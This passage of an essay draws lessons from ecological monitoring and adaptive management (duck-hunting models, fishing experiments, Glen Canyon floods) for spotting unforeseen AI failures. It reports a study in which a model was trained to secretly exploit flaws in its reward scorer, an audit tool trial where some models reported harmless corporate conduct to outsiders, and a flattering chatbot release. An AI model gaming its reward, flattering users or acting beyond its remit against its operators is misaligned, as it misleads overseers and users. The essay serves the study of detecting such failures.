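Lindenmayer and colleagues also advise researchers to spend time in the field and know the natural history of the place, because satellites and models can miss what a person on the ground would see. In three of the four programmes, early computer models poorly predicted how the system later behaved. Teams should also be ready to start work immediately after a fire or storm. After severe wildfires in Victoria, Australia, in 2009, researchers who went in quickly found small mammals still alive in the most badly burned forest, and the population recovered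 from these survivors. Lindenmayer and colleagues want some research money to be free of narrow milestones, and they complain that an "epidemic of busyness" leaves scientists too little time to think about odd results.

Another recommendation is to keep samples. Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, has stored crop samples for so long that scientists could test old harvests for radioactivity. An AI developer can similarly archive model weights, training data and a sample of transcripts. When somebody reports a strange behaviour in a new model, researchers can then check whether older models had it too.

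This is sensible advice from experienced people, but the evidence for it is weak. All four programmes were successful, and the paper has no comparison group of long, well-designed programmes that found nothing unexpected. Its graph showing surprises becoming more frequent after seven to ten years is explicitly hypothetical. Long monitoring is also harder in AI, because a developer may replace a model after a year or two. Slow effects are more likely to appear in the users, the company's working habits and the wider information environment, which last longer.

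### Broad surveillance or a stated question

Ecologists disagree about whether to look for surprises on purpose. Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, argue for targeted monitoring, in which managers write down rival hypotheses about how a population will respond to their actions and collect data to distinguish between those hypotheses. The alternative is surveillance monitoring, such as national surveys of breeding birds, which tracks many species over large areas without such hypotheses.

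Nichols and Williams object that surveillance is slow and roundabout. Managers wait several years for a statistically significant decline, then pay for another study to find its cause, while the population continues to shrink. Even then, they still have to find a remedy. Nichols and Williams also suspect that some agencies collect "baseline" data to put off difficult decisions.

They concede that surveillance has detected unexpected changes, such as the decline of farmland birds in Britain. But no programme can be sure of detecting such changes, and targeted programmes detect some too. A North American survey designed to help set duck-hunting rules revealed an unforeseen decline in pintails in the late 1970s and 1980s. With so many known problems underfunded, they see little case for a programme designed only to find new ones. *Eight things you should never do in a monitoring program* more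 bluntly describes collecting large amounts of data and then wondering what to ask as "doing science backwards".

On the other side, *Sensing Forests Directly*, which defends permanent forest plots, objects to funding each census through short-term grants for testing hypotheses. Important results often come from repeating the same measurements for decades, and nobody can predict what those results will be.

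Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, turned the quarrel into a calculation. A manager splits a budget between a targeted programme (1) and a surveillance programme (2). Each has a probability q of providing the information needed for a management benefit worth R, and a probability p of detecting an unforeseen problem if one arises. Such a problem arises with probability f and costs C if both programmes miss it. The expected net benefit is

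V = R[1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − fC(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the whole budget must go to one programme, surveillance is the better choice only when

p₂ − p₁ > (R ÷ fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the targeted programme is 60 percentage points more likely than surveillance to deliver the management benefit, and that benefit is worth half the expected loss from an unforeseen problem. Surveillance is then the better choice only if it is more than 30 percentage points more likely to detect the problem.

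Most managers can divide their budget between targeted monitoring and surveillance. Wintle and colleagues give an invented example of a threatened insect with 200 colonies. Good management information would add 10 colonies, and an unforeseen event with a probability of 1 per cent would destroy 100. Spending all of a $100,000 budget on targeted monitoring yields an average of 7.0 extra colonies, compared with 2.05 for surveillance. The best choice is to put 57 per cent into targeted monitoring and the rest into surveillance. If the budget is less than about $70,000, it is best to spend everything on targeted monitoring.

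Nearly all the benefit of the mixed budget comes from surveillance giving managers a second chance to obtain ordinary management information. Detecting surprises adds little. The expected loss from the unforeseen event is one colony (1 per cent of 100), and surveillance has at most about a 5 per cent chance of detecting it, so detection saves about a twentieth of a colony on average. If the event had a 10 per cent probability and would destroy all 200 colonies, the same chance of detection would save one colony on average. The value of looking for surprises therefore depends on f, C and p, which are the hardest quantities to estimate. Wintle and colleagues suggest counting how often an agency has had to pay for unplanned emergency work, which might give an estimate of f to within a factor of ten.

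Their real cases support a more modest use of surveillance, to confirm what somebody has already noticed. Property owners in the eastern United States first reported bats dying of what turned out to be white-nose syndrome, and existing surveys of threatened bats then showed how far and how fast the populations were falling. In Tasmania, officials had counted mammals by spotlight from the roadside since 1975. When a contagious facial cancer spread among Tasmanian devils, scientists used those counts to link the disease to the devils' decline without waiting for a new study. By then, uninfected populations would have been hard to find for comparison.

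The long experiments do not fit neatly on either side. The Portal plots began with a question about rodents, ants and plants. The fenced plots in Kenya that Riginos, Kimuyu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Getting better with age* also began with a question. Since 1995, researchers have kept different combinations of cattle, wild grazers and very large animals such as elephants off these four-hectare plots. Within a few years they found the competition between cattle and wildlife that they had predicted. The mix of plants took 5 to 10 years to differ significantly between treatments, and soil chemistry took about 20 years to differ. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that wildlife and cattle can help each other in wet seasons. For the first 10 to 15 years, they funded the experiment by attaching a new short-term question to each grant application.

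Twombly (2017), in *Challenges facing the study of ecological surprises*, describes a compromise in which a focused question gives researchers the context to recognise a surprise, and reliable long-term funding keeps them there until it happens. One US National Science Foundation programme supports only researchers who have already studied a process for at least six years. For an AI developer, this suggests asking specific questions about a model while keeping records broad enough to check suspicions that arise later. Storing records is cheap compared with ecological fieldwork, though users' privacy limits what a company should keep.

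### Why surprises go unpublished

Many surprises never reach a journal. A two-year grant may run out before anyone can tell a real change from a bad season, and an observation made once, without controls, is hard to get past reviewers. The first reaction is often to suspect a mistake, as Barkai's supervisor did when the lobsters died at Marcus Island. Wintle and colleagues add that vast amounts of agencies' monitoring data go unanalysed, so some surprises have probably been recorded without anyone noticing them.

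Published papers can also hide surprises. The psychologist Norbert Kerr described in 1998 how researchers present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had held it all along. Their paper then omits that they had expected something else. Readers cannot learn from such papers how often ecologists are wrong, which is one reason the Doak survey asked ecologists directly.

Open data help with the first problem. The Portal Project publishes its counts almost as soon as it collects them, and the counts have contributed to more than 100 papers. Researchers can fix the second only by writing down what they expect before they look, as the discoverers of emergent misalignment did when they asked colleagues to rate possible results. AI companies have further reasons to stay silent. An unexplained failure can lead to lawsuits and bad press, and describing it may teach others how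 to cause it.

### What AI incident reports collect

By late 2026, AI developers had some legal duties to report failures, and outsiders had set up several channels for collecting reports of them. These channels differ in how easily they can record a failure that fits no existing category.

| Channel | What leads to an entry | Room for an unfamiliar failure | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm that a model directly or indirectly caused, or a serious security breach | Wide as to cause, but only after serious harm or a breach | No duty to publish individual reports |
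| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Narrow | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | A published account of harm or near harm involving AI | Wide, if somebody has written about it | All entries |
| Open-ended audits | An auditor sees something odd | Wide, within what auditors think to try | What the auditor or developer releases |
| Analysis of real use | Many users have similar conversations | Wide for common patterns, poor for rare ones | What the developer releases |

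The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

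A definition based on results suits unlisted failures fairly well, because it applies even when nobody has named the cause. The Code's form also covers the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses. But a company has to file only once the harm is serious. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after days of use, before anyone had tied it to a serious injury, so it would probably not have triggered a report. Emergent misalignment, which researchers found in a laboratory, would not have either.

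SB 53 is stricter about categories. Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: loss of control that injures somebody, deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and harm from one of the law's catastrophic risks. A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form has space for a plain description of what happened and for an explanation of why the event qualifies, so an engineer with a puzzling failure would have to argue that it fits one of the four categories. Members of the public can also file reports. The state's first summary is due from January 2027, so no public figures are available yet.

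Anyone can submit an account to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that Sean McGregor started with the non-profit Partnership on AI. Editors review each submission and group accounts of the same event, and researchers add categories afterwards. This order helps the database capture surprises, because nobody has to classify an event to submit it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The rise may reflect more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The database cannot be used to separate these explanations, because it does not record how often people used each system without trouble. It also lacks most failures that never make the news.

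Audits can find problems before they harm anyone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Outside auditors usually have no more access than that fourth team, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary release does not.

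Software such as Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, can widen the search. It uses one AI model to hold long simulated conversations with another, and a third to score the results. In an initial trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, some models tried to report supposed corporate wrongdoing to outsiders even when the company's conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The instructions can be about anything, but the scoring uses a list of named concerns, so a strange transcript that scores low on all of them may go unread. Reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts would be an easy way to check for such cases.

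Developers can also study what real users do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and then has a model name each group. Because the names come last, analysts can find patterns they had no category for. Clio revealed networks of accounts producing search-engine spam through conversations that looked harmless individually. To protect privacy, it drops groups with too few users. This rule is reasonable, but it removes failures that have happened only once or twice, which are the most useful for estimating how many remain unseen.

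### Estimating unseen species and unseen failures

In the early 1940s, after two years of collecting butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect to catch if he went back. He had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. The rare species in a collection help us estimate how many are missing from it. A species caught only once was nearly missed, and if there are many of those, others probably were missed.

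Anne Chao published a simple version of this reasoning in 1984. Let f₁ be the number of species seen once, f₂ the number seen twice and f₀ the unknown number never seen. Suppose that every species turns up λ times on average over the whole survey, independently and at random. The Poisson formula then gives the expected numbers in the ratio

f₀ : f₁ : f₂ = 1 : λ : λ²/2

and eliminating λ gives

f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

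Some species are more common than others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that, when this is so, Chao's estimate is a lower bound on the expected number of unseen species. For Corbet's butterflies, the estimate is about 94 unseen species.

The same arithmetic works for failures. Suppose a developer has records of 200 incidents with one model and has sorted them into types, of which 18 have occurred once and 9 twice. The estimate is

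18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18

so at least 18 further types probably exist that nobody has recorded. With samples this small the figure is rough. Chao's formula for the uncertainty gives a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 55.

A related method, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Imagine removing one of the 200 incidents at random and asking whether its type appears among the other 199. It fails to appear only if the incident was one of the 18 that occurred once. The chance is therefore

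18 ÷ 200 = 9 per cent

with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. A formula that combines the two estimates predicts about 11 new types in the next 200 incidents if nothing else changes. A manager could use such a figure to plan how many investigators to keep free for problems with no owner. It contains no information about severity, however. The 18 unseen types might all be trivial, or one of them might be a disaster.

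Software testers already use these methods. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to see what breaks. Marcel Böhme proposed in *STADS* (2018) that testers treat each input as a sample and each newly exercised part of the code as a species. They can then use the Good–Turing method to estimate how likely the next input is to reach a new part of the code, which gives a cautious upper limit on the chance that it will expose a new kind of bug. A tester who has found no bugs can use this limit to decide when to stop.

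*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and colleagues, 2021) later identified a serious flaw in this approach. Modern fuzzers use earlier results to concentrate on promising inputs, so the sampling changes during a test. The ordinary estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk, and a tester who trusted them might stop far too early. The paper also proposed corrections. People who try to break AI models also change tactics when something works, so the same bias is likely to affect records from their tests.

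Researchers have applied the statistics to language models, though for other purposes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good–Turing idea to argue that a well-calibrated model will invent certain kinds of facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how much models know beyond what they reveal in a limited number of answers. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the unseen failure types of a deployed AI model.

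One reason may be that failures have no natural categories equivalent to species. Two butterfly experts will mostly agree on whether two specimens belong to the same species, but analysts might classify a chatbot encouraging a user to stop taking medication as flattery, bad medical advice or a separate type of failure. The table shows how the example changes when analysts sort the same 200 incidents slightly differently.

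| Sorting | Types seen once | Types seen twice | Minimum unseen types | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge six of the single cases into three pairs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6% |
| Original | 18 | 9 | 18 | 9% |
| Split three of the pairs into single cases | 24 | 6 | 48 | 12% |

Sorting six incidents differently can change the estimate of unseen types from 18 to 6 or 48. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type changes much less, so it is the safer number to report. Developers could also have two analysts sort the incidents independently and publish both results.

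Uneven reporting can distort the estimated chance of a new type of incident in either direction. Journalists like novelty, so a common failure may get one article and then none, which makes it look rare and inflates the estimate. A form that makes staff assign every incident to one of ten existing types has the opposite effect. Once each type has dozens of cases, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, even if new types are occurring, because staff have no way to record them.

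The methods also assume that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Corbet could go back to the same forests, but a developer that has replaced its model, or connected it to new tools, is no longer sampling from the same source. The 9 per cent figure would then apply only to the earlier version. Splitting the records by model version solves this but leaves fewer incidents for each. The most defensible figure would come from having people read a random sample of one version's conversations before anyone draws up the list of types. Only the developer can draw that sample, and it would have to do so before the next release.

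## How adaptive management works and what its experiments found

In adaptive management, managers treat a policy partly as an experiment and revise it based on the results. One example is the proposal to vary hatchery releases in British Columbia to learn why fewer salmon survive at sea.

### Six steps

*Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2012), a guide for the US Department of the Interior, divides the work into a planning phase and a repeated cycle. The scheme can be summarised in six steps, illustrated here with an invented hatchery programme.

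1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on a goal, such as the largest catch that leaves wild salmon no worse off.
2. They list the actions they are willing to take, for example releasing 2, 4 or 6 million young fish a year.
3. Scientists turn rival explanations into models, and use each model to predict what every action would do.
4. Managers choose an action and carry it out.
5. Field staff measure the results that the models disagree about.
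6. Analysts compare the predictions with the results and put more confidence in the models that did better. Managers then choose again.

The last three steps may repeat every year. Participants should also reopen the first three occasionally, because people's goals change and all the models may be wrong. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) gives the example of alligators in Florida. Managers at first wanted only to avoid a decline in the population. When alligators multiplied and residents complained, the managers changed the goal to keeping numbers within 25 per cent of their 1980s level.

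The third step makes surprises easier to recognise. In *Appraising Adaptive Management*, Lee (1999) pointed out that an explicit model of an ecosystem gives managers a baseline for defining surprise. Lee, a social scientist who had tried to use the method as a decision-maker, also wanted a clear hypothesis, control of outside influences and chances to repeat the experiment. He admitted that all three are hard to achieve in the field, but thought managers could often settle for an explanation that is more likely than not to be right, a much lower standard than in laboratory science.

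### Acting for results and acting to learn

The fourth step is hard because each action affects what managers learn as well as the catch, and they may learn nothing from the action that gives the best catch. Engineers call this the dual control problem.

Suppose a fishery lands 100 tonnes a year. Some biologists think fishing is holding the stock down, so that halving the fishing effort would raise the catch to 130 tonnes. Others think food limits the stock, in which case halving the effort would cut the catch to 50 tonnes. The manager considers the two views equally likely. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the stock responds at once.)

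Halving the effort would yield 90 tonnes on average, so a manager who wants the best catch next year keeps the effort unchanged. The same reasoning applies every year after that, because a catch of 100 tonnes fits both views equally well and so doesn't show which is right. The total catch over ten years is 1,000 tonnes.

Another manager halves the effort for one year as a test. After that, the manager knows which view is right and can choose between 130 and 100 tonnes a year, which averages 115. The expected total is

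90 + 9 × 115 = 1,125 tonnes

The test loses 10 tonnes on average in the first year and gains 15 in each later year. If it took T years to give a clear answer, the total would be 90T + 115(10 − T), which is more than 1,000 only if T is less than 6. A slow experiment can therefore lose more than its answer gains. An experiment is also a waste if managers would do the same thing whatever it found.

The manager who runs the test is practising active adaptive management, because they chose it partly to reduce uncertainty. A passive adaptive manager writes down both views, chooses the action with the best expected result and learns from whatever follows. That manager would learn nothing in this fishery, though in a real fishery the weather might cause some variation to learn from.

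A merely reactive manager cuts the quota after a bad year and raises it after a good one, without making rival predictions. Lee warns that extreme years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones regardless of management, so such a manager may credit the cut with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, describe "wait-and-see" managers, who refrain from acting and hope that natural variation will teach them enough. These managers avoid the risks of intervening but do not learn what intervening would do.

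### Setting the duck season

The programme that ecologists most often cite as a success, which sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States, is passive. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* recounts that in the 1960s and early 1970s some people wanted tight limits on shooting mallards and others very generous ones. Nobody could say how much hunting affected the population, and decades of further analysis gave mixed answers. In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began to build the disagreement into its yearly decision instead of waiting for scientists to resolve it.

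One dispute was over whether hunting deaths add to deaths from other causes (additive) or are offset, up to a limit, by fewer deaths from other causes (compensatory). The compensatory models in use in 2001 assumed that hunters could kill 19 per cent of adult males without changing the number that survived the year. The other dispute was over whether a larger population reduces the number of young per adult a little or a lot. Combining the two views in each dispute gives four models, each of which started with a weight of 25 per cent.

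Every spring, crews count mallards from the air and estimate the number of prairie ponds, where many of the ducks breed. Analysts use each model to calculate how likely that year's count was, and then apply Bayes' rule:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of old weight × likelihood over all four models)

The table shows the calculation for the 1999 update. The weights are the revised ones Johnson published in *Adaptive Harvest Management* for the 2002 season. The likelihoods follow from those weights and are scaled so that the best model's likelihood is 1.

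| Model | Weight in 1998 | Likelihood of the 1999 count | Weight × likelihood | Weight in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive deaths, weak crowding | 28% | 1.00 | 0.280 | 47% |
| Compensatory deaths, weak crowding | 27% | 0.83 | 0.228 | 38% |
| Additive deaths, strong crowding | 22% | 0.23 | 0.052 | 9% |
| Compensatory deaths, strong crowding | 22% | 0.16 | 0.036 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.596, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Mallards had increased from an already high number, which was unlikely under the models with strong crowding. The count was much weaker evidence on whether hunting deaths are additive.

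The weights then feed into the hunting rule. For every combination of mallard and pond numbers, a computer finds the type of season that should give the largest total harvest over the long term. In the early years, the calculation gave less value to harvests likely to leave the population below a target of 8.7 million. Officials look up the year's numbers in the resulting table. Johnson's *Adaptive Harvest Management* report for the 2001 season reproduces tables that show how much the weights could matter. With 6.5 million mallards and 2.5 million Canadian ponds, the 1995 rule called for a liberal season. In 1996, after nearly all the weight had shifted to the models with additive deaths, the rule called for a restrictive season at the same numbers. Along the Mississippi, that would have meant 30 days of hunting instead of 50, and three ducks a day instead of five.

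### When none of the duck models fitted

By 2001 the programme seemed to have identified the best model, which had 97 per cent of the weight. Both models with compensatory deaths were at the minimum weight the analysts allowed. By 2002 the programme had lost most of this apparent knowledge.

| Model | 2001 weight, as published that year | 2001 weight, recalculated in 2002 | 2019 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
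| Additive deaths, strong crowding | 97.5% | 8.6% | Near zero |
| Additive deaths, weak crowding | 2.5% | 45.7% | 72% |
| Compensatory deaths, weak crowding | 0.001% | 40.5% | 28% |
| Compensatory deaths, strong crowding | 0.001% | 5.2% | Near zero |

The programme's working group had found two faults. All four models relied on estimates of survival and reproduction that made their predictions 11 per cent too high on average. The model with additive deaths and strong crowding predicted the slowest growth, so it came closest to the counts for a reason unrelated to its biology. The update of the models' weights also left out some random errors common to all the models, so each count seemed far more informative than it was. In the original calculation, the 1996 count alone cut the combined weight of the two compensatory models from 50 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. With both faults corrected,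 the same count left every model's weight within half a percentage point of 25 per cent.

As in the lobster example, Bayes' rule could not have revealed an error that every listed model shared. People found it by comparing predictions with counts, which was possible because the predictions were numerical and had been recorded. They did not know the cause in 2002, so they applied a correction to all the models and kept looking. The error seems to have done little harm to the ducks. Johnson judged that the favoured model, though mistaken, had kept the regulations in line with the state of the population because its pessimism offset the bias.

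The corrected models could also be far off. Their weighted average prediction for 1999 was 8.1 million mallards in the main survey area, but the count was 10.8 million. The gap was about two standard errors, so it could have been chance, but Johnson thought the large errors in 1997 and 1999 probably reflected environmental factors the models left out. The 1999 count nevertheless produced the largest shift in the revised weights up to 2002. The formula used the error as evidence about crowding, even though the error may have come from something missing from the models.

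Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022), in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*, compared the programme's forecasts for 1996 to 2019 with a simple rule that next year's population will equal this year's. The rule contains no biology, yet its typical error was the same as that of the top-weighted model, and its systematic bias was less than a sixth as large. They also doubted how much could be learned about hunting from the model weights. Harvest rates are highly correlated with changes in mallard density, and the four models did not allow natural survival to depend on crowding. The support for additive deaths may therefore result from that omission.

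A benchmark like this can show managers that their whole list of models is predicting poorly, but not what to add. In 2022 the Service replaced the four models with a single one (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2024). Analysts now use each year's data to estimate how far hunting deaths add to natural ones, and the estimate can fall anywhere between the two old positions.

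Another weakness is that the programme has hardly varied its treatment. The liberal season has applied every year since 1995, according to the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission. The Service expects hunters to take about 11 per cent of adult male mallards from the central population in a liberal season and 5.5 per cent in a restrictive one, but it has never been able to check the second figure under the current rules because there has been no restrictive season. The changes it has made are also hard to interpret. In 2002 it allowed seasons to open earlier and close later, and expected this to raise the harvest rate by about 15 per cent. The later estimate is 4 per cent, but the Service strongly cautions against relying on it because there were no controls.

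The programme has used the same type of season for three decades, so it has little direct evidence of what a shorter one would do. That gap matters more when duck numbers fall. Mallards declined to 5.9 million in 2026, 26 per cent below the long-term average, according to figures from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, reported by HuntingLife. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* attributes the decline mainly to drought and lost wetlands. Drought is a plausible cause, since ducks need ponds to breed. The report expects liberal seasons again in 2027–28.

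### Trawling on Australia's north-west shelf

Fisheries scientists in Australia had a similar list of rival explanations, but they changed the fishing to find out which was right. Foreign fleets, mostly from Taiwan, had trawled the north-west shelf heavily since the early 1970s. Valuable emperors and snappers became scarcer, while cheaper threadfin bream and lizardfish became more common. The nets also brought up fewer sponges and other animals that grow on the seabed.

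Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, considered four explanations. Each species might be responding to fishing in its own way. The valuable fish might have been suppressing the cheap ones until trawlers removed them, or the cheap fish might now be suppressing the valuable ones. Or the trawls might be destroying the seabed habitat that emperors and snappers need. If so, a trap fishery, which would damage the seabed much less, might eventually be worth more than the trawl fishery. The researchers could not distinguish habitat damage from competition using the existing data, because the fish and the seabed had changed together.

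Before starting, Sainsbury estimated whether the knowledge gained from a test would be worth the catches lost to it, which is the dual control problem applied to a real fishery. Managers then split the area into three zones. They closed one to trawling in 1985 and another in 1987, and left the third open. Research ships surveyed the fish and the seabed for about five years.

Emperors, snappers and small seabed animals increased in the zone closed in 1985 and declined in the zone that stayed open. Cameras on trawl nets showed that the gear dislodged most of the large sponges it struck. The habitat explanation became the most probable of the four, and managers later kept much of the area closed to trawlers but allowed traps.

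Each treatment had only one zone, so some local difference could have contributed to the result. Closing two zones in different years makes a change in the ocean a less likely explanation, because it would have had to affect each zone at the right time. Large sponges had barely recovered after five years, so anyone who judged the closure only by them at that point would have thought it had failed.

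### Line fishing on the Great Barrier Reef

Unlike the trawl closures, the Great Barrier Reef experiment had replication. Carl Walters and Sainsbury proposed a large fishing experiment there in 1990, and a team led by Bruce Mapstone began the fieldwork for a version of it in 1995. The team used 24 reefs in four clusters of six, spread along much of the Great Barrier Reef, and gave each cluster the same set of treatments.

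| Reefs in each cluster | Status before | What the experiment changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Closed to fishing | Nothing, so they served as controls |
| Two | Closed to fishing | Opened for a year, one in 1997 and one in 1999, then closed again |
| Two | Open to fishing | Fished harder for a year, one in 1997 and one in 1999, then closed for five years |

Starting the treatments in two different years guards against the first year being unusual, as 1997 was. Cyclone Justin struck that March, and afterwards commercial catch rates fell for coral trout and rose for red throat emperor. Without reefs whose status stayed the same, researchers could easily have mistaken an effect of the storm for an effect of fishing.

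Divers and research fishing crews followed the reefs for about a decade. Coral trout, the main target of the fishery, were generally more numerous, larger and older on closed reefs than on open ones, but the two differed little in the northern cluster near Lizard Island. If the team had studied only one cluster, managers might have concluded that closures do not work or that they bring the same benefit everywhere, depending on the cluster. The team found little sign that fishing for trout had changed the numbers of the smaller fish that trout eat.

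Mapstone's group used the results in computer models to compare possible catch limits and closures. This was useful because the size of the effect had been uncertain, though hardly anyone doubted its direction. The experiment's main findings concerned species and questions the researchers had chosen in advance, and it was not designed to search for unknown effects of fishing.

### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

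Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, traps most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon. The river below the dam became clear and cold. Sandbars wore away, rainbow trout flourished near the dam, and the humpback chub, a native fish adapted to warm, muddy water, declined. Starting in 1996, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, tried to rebuild the sandbars by releasing artificial floods.

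There is only one Grand Canyon, so the researchers had no untouched river for comparison. They could only repeat the flood and measure the results each time. The first flood, in spring 1996, lasted seven days at 45,000 cubic feet per second, almost twice the usual maximum release. The planners believed that sand from tributaries collected on the riverbed for years between floods, and that high water would lift it onto the banks.

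The flood did raise the sandbars, but there was less sand on the bed than the planners had assumed. The water carried less sand as the flood went on, and much of the new deposit came from the lower parts of existing bars. Later measurements showed that ordinary dam releases could wash new sand downstream within weeks or months. The planners had been wrong about a process they had named, and they used the sand measurements to correct the error. They timed the floods of November 2004 and March 2008 to follow large deliveries of sand from tributaries, and shortened each to 60 hours. In 2012 the Bureau adopted a standing rule for deciding when enough sand had arrived, and by 2018 it had run five autumn floods under that rule. Many sandbars grew after these floods and then eroded over the following months, so the floods work only if managers keep repeating them.

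The sandbar plans did not account for how trout would respond. After the 2008 flood, about four times as many young trout survived near the dam as researchers had expected from the number of eggs. The flood had apparently cleaned the gravel and increased the supply of insects that young trout eat. Over the next few years, many trout moved downstream towards the main home of the humpback chub, where they can eat young chub and compete with them for food. The flood was meant partly to help native fish, but it had increased a suspected threat to them. The 2004 flood did not produce a similar boom, and the difference in season may explain why, though two floods in different years are not enough to establish that.

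The evidence on the chub is even harder to interpret, and nobody can say how much of their recovery is due to trout removal. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed more than 19,000 rainbow trout from the stretch where most of the chub lived. Chub numbers rose, which seemed to support the idea that trout had been holding them down. But trout also declined in a comparison stretch where nobody was removing them. Meanwhile, drought had lowered Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, so the turbines drew warmer water from nearer the surface, which helps young chub grow. Biologists later found many chub in the western Grand Canyon, where they had been rare, and the government moved the species from endangered to threatened in 2021.

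The same warming later brought a worse problem by making the river warm enough for smallmouth bass to breed. As Lake Powell fell to record lows, bass near its surface passed through the turbines alive, and in summer 2022 biologists found young bass in a slough a few miles below the dam. Bass eat small fish, including chub, and have devastated native fish elsewhere in the Colorado basin. The National Park Service poisoned the slough in 2022 and 2023. From July to November 2024, the Bureau mixed in cold water from pipes much deeper in the reservoir to keep the river too cool for bass to breed. This water bypasses the turbines, so it generates no electricity.

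Artificial floods also require the deep pipes. After a flood in April 2023, when the reservoir was low, inspectors found that collapsing bubbles had damaged the inside of the pipes. The Bureau decided against a flood in spring 2025, while crews relined the pipes and reshaped the slough where bass had bred. The rules for sharing shortages and operating Lake Powell expire at the end of 2026, and in January 2026 the Bureau published a draft assessment of possible replacements. Water levels under the next rules could affect the bass more than any single flood, because a higher reservoir keeps warm water and bass away from the turbines.

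### Tested hypotheses and unforeseen effects

The two Australian experiments succeeded mostly by testing ideas already proposed. The north-west shelf team could measure habitat damage because it was one of their four explanations and they had planned seabed surveys. On the Great Barrier Reef, the main gain was a better estimate of an effect that people already expected. The sandbar work at Glen Canyon also tested an existing idea. The floods there refuted a stated belief about where sand collects, so managers changed the timing of the floods.

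No hypothesis about sand, however, would have led researchers to the trout boom. They detected it because they were already counting young trout below the dam to study the effects of its ordinary operations. The bass also turned up during fish monitoring, though they reached the river because of drought and low water rather than an experimental flood. In the duck programme, analysts discovered the bias in the models by comparing old forecasts with counts, which the yearly update did not require.

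These programmes caught unforeseen effects because they measured more than the question under test required, or because they made predictions precise enough that people could see when they were wrong. Deliberate experiments helped by creating changes for people to notice, but the 2008 flood would have looked like a success if the Glen Canyon team had measured only sandbars.

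## Why most adaptive management programmes stalled

Unlike the duck seasons, the Australian fishing experiments and the Glen Canyon floods, most attempts at adaptive management never changed anything in order to learn from it. By 1997 Carl Walters, one of the method's founders, had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts over twenty years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but Walters thought only two of those were well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, nobody could identify a practical experiment. The remaining 16 had either vanished without a visible product or become stuck in an "apparently endless process" of refining models.

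### What the counts can show

Seven of the 25 plans, or 28 per cent, became experiments. But the sample comes from one scientist's career and covers only rivers and coasts, where experiments are expensive and many parties have a say. Ten years later, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (Walters, 2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts, ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had also failed, in the sense that no experimental programme ever began.

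*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 relevant articles that used the term "adaptive management", 61 of which claimed to describe it in practice. Those 61 covered 54 separate projects. According to the abstract, 13 projects had published monitoring data, but according to the results section, 27 had quantitative results and 13 also compared them with an explicit model. So either about a quarter or half of the projects had published data, depending on which passage is right.

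Less than 5 per cent of the articles (61 of 1,336) reported using adaptive management. This is not a success rate, because an article about theory is not a failed programme. The final 13 include the Northwest Forest Plan, whose own evaluators were disappointed, so they are not all successes either. The search also found no fisheries projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, so it missed the trawling and reef experiments in Australia. Westgate and colleagues suspect that more fisheries work is in books and technical reports.

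Another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. Many were recent, so some of the projects may have later produced results. Others may never have got past planning, and a count of articles does not show how many fall into each group.

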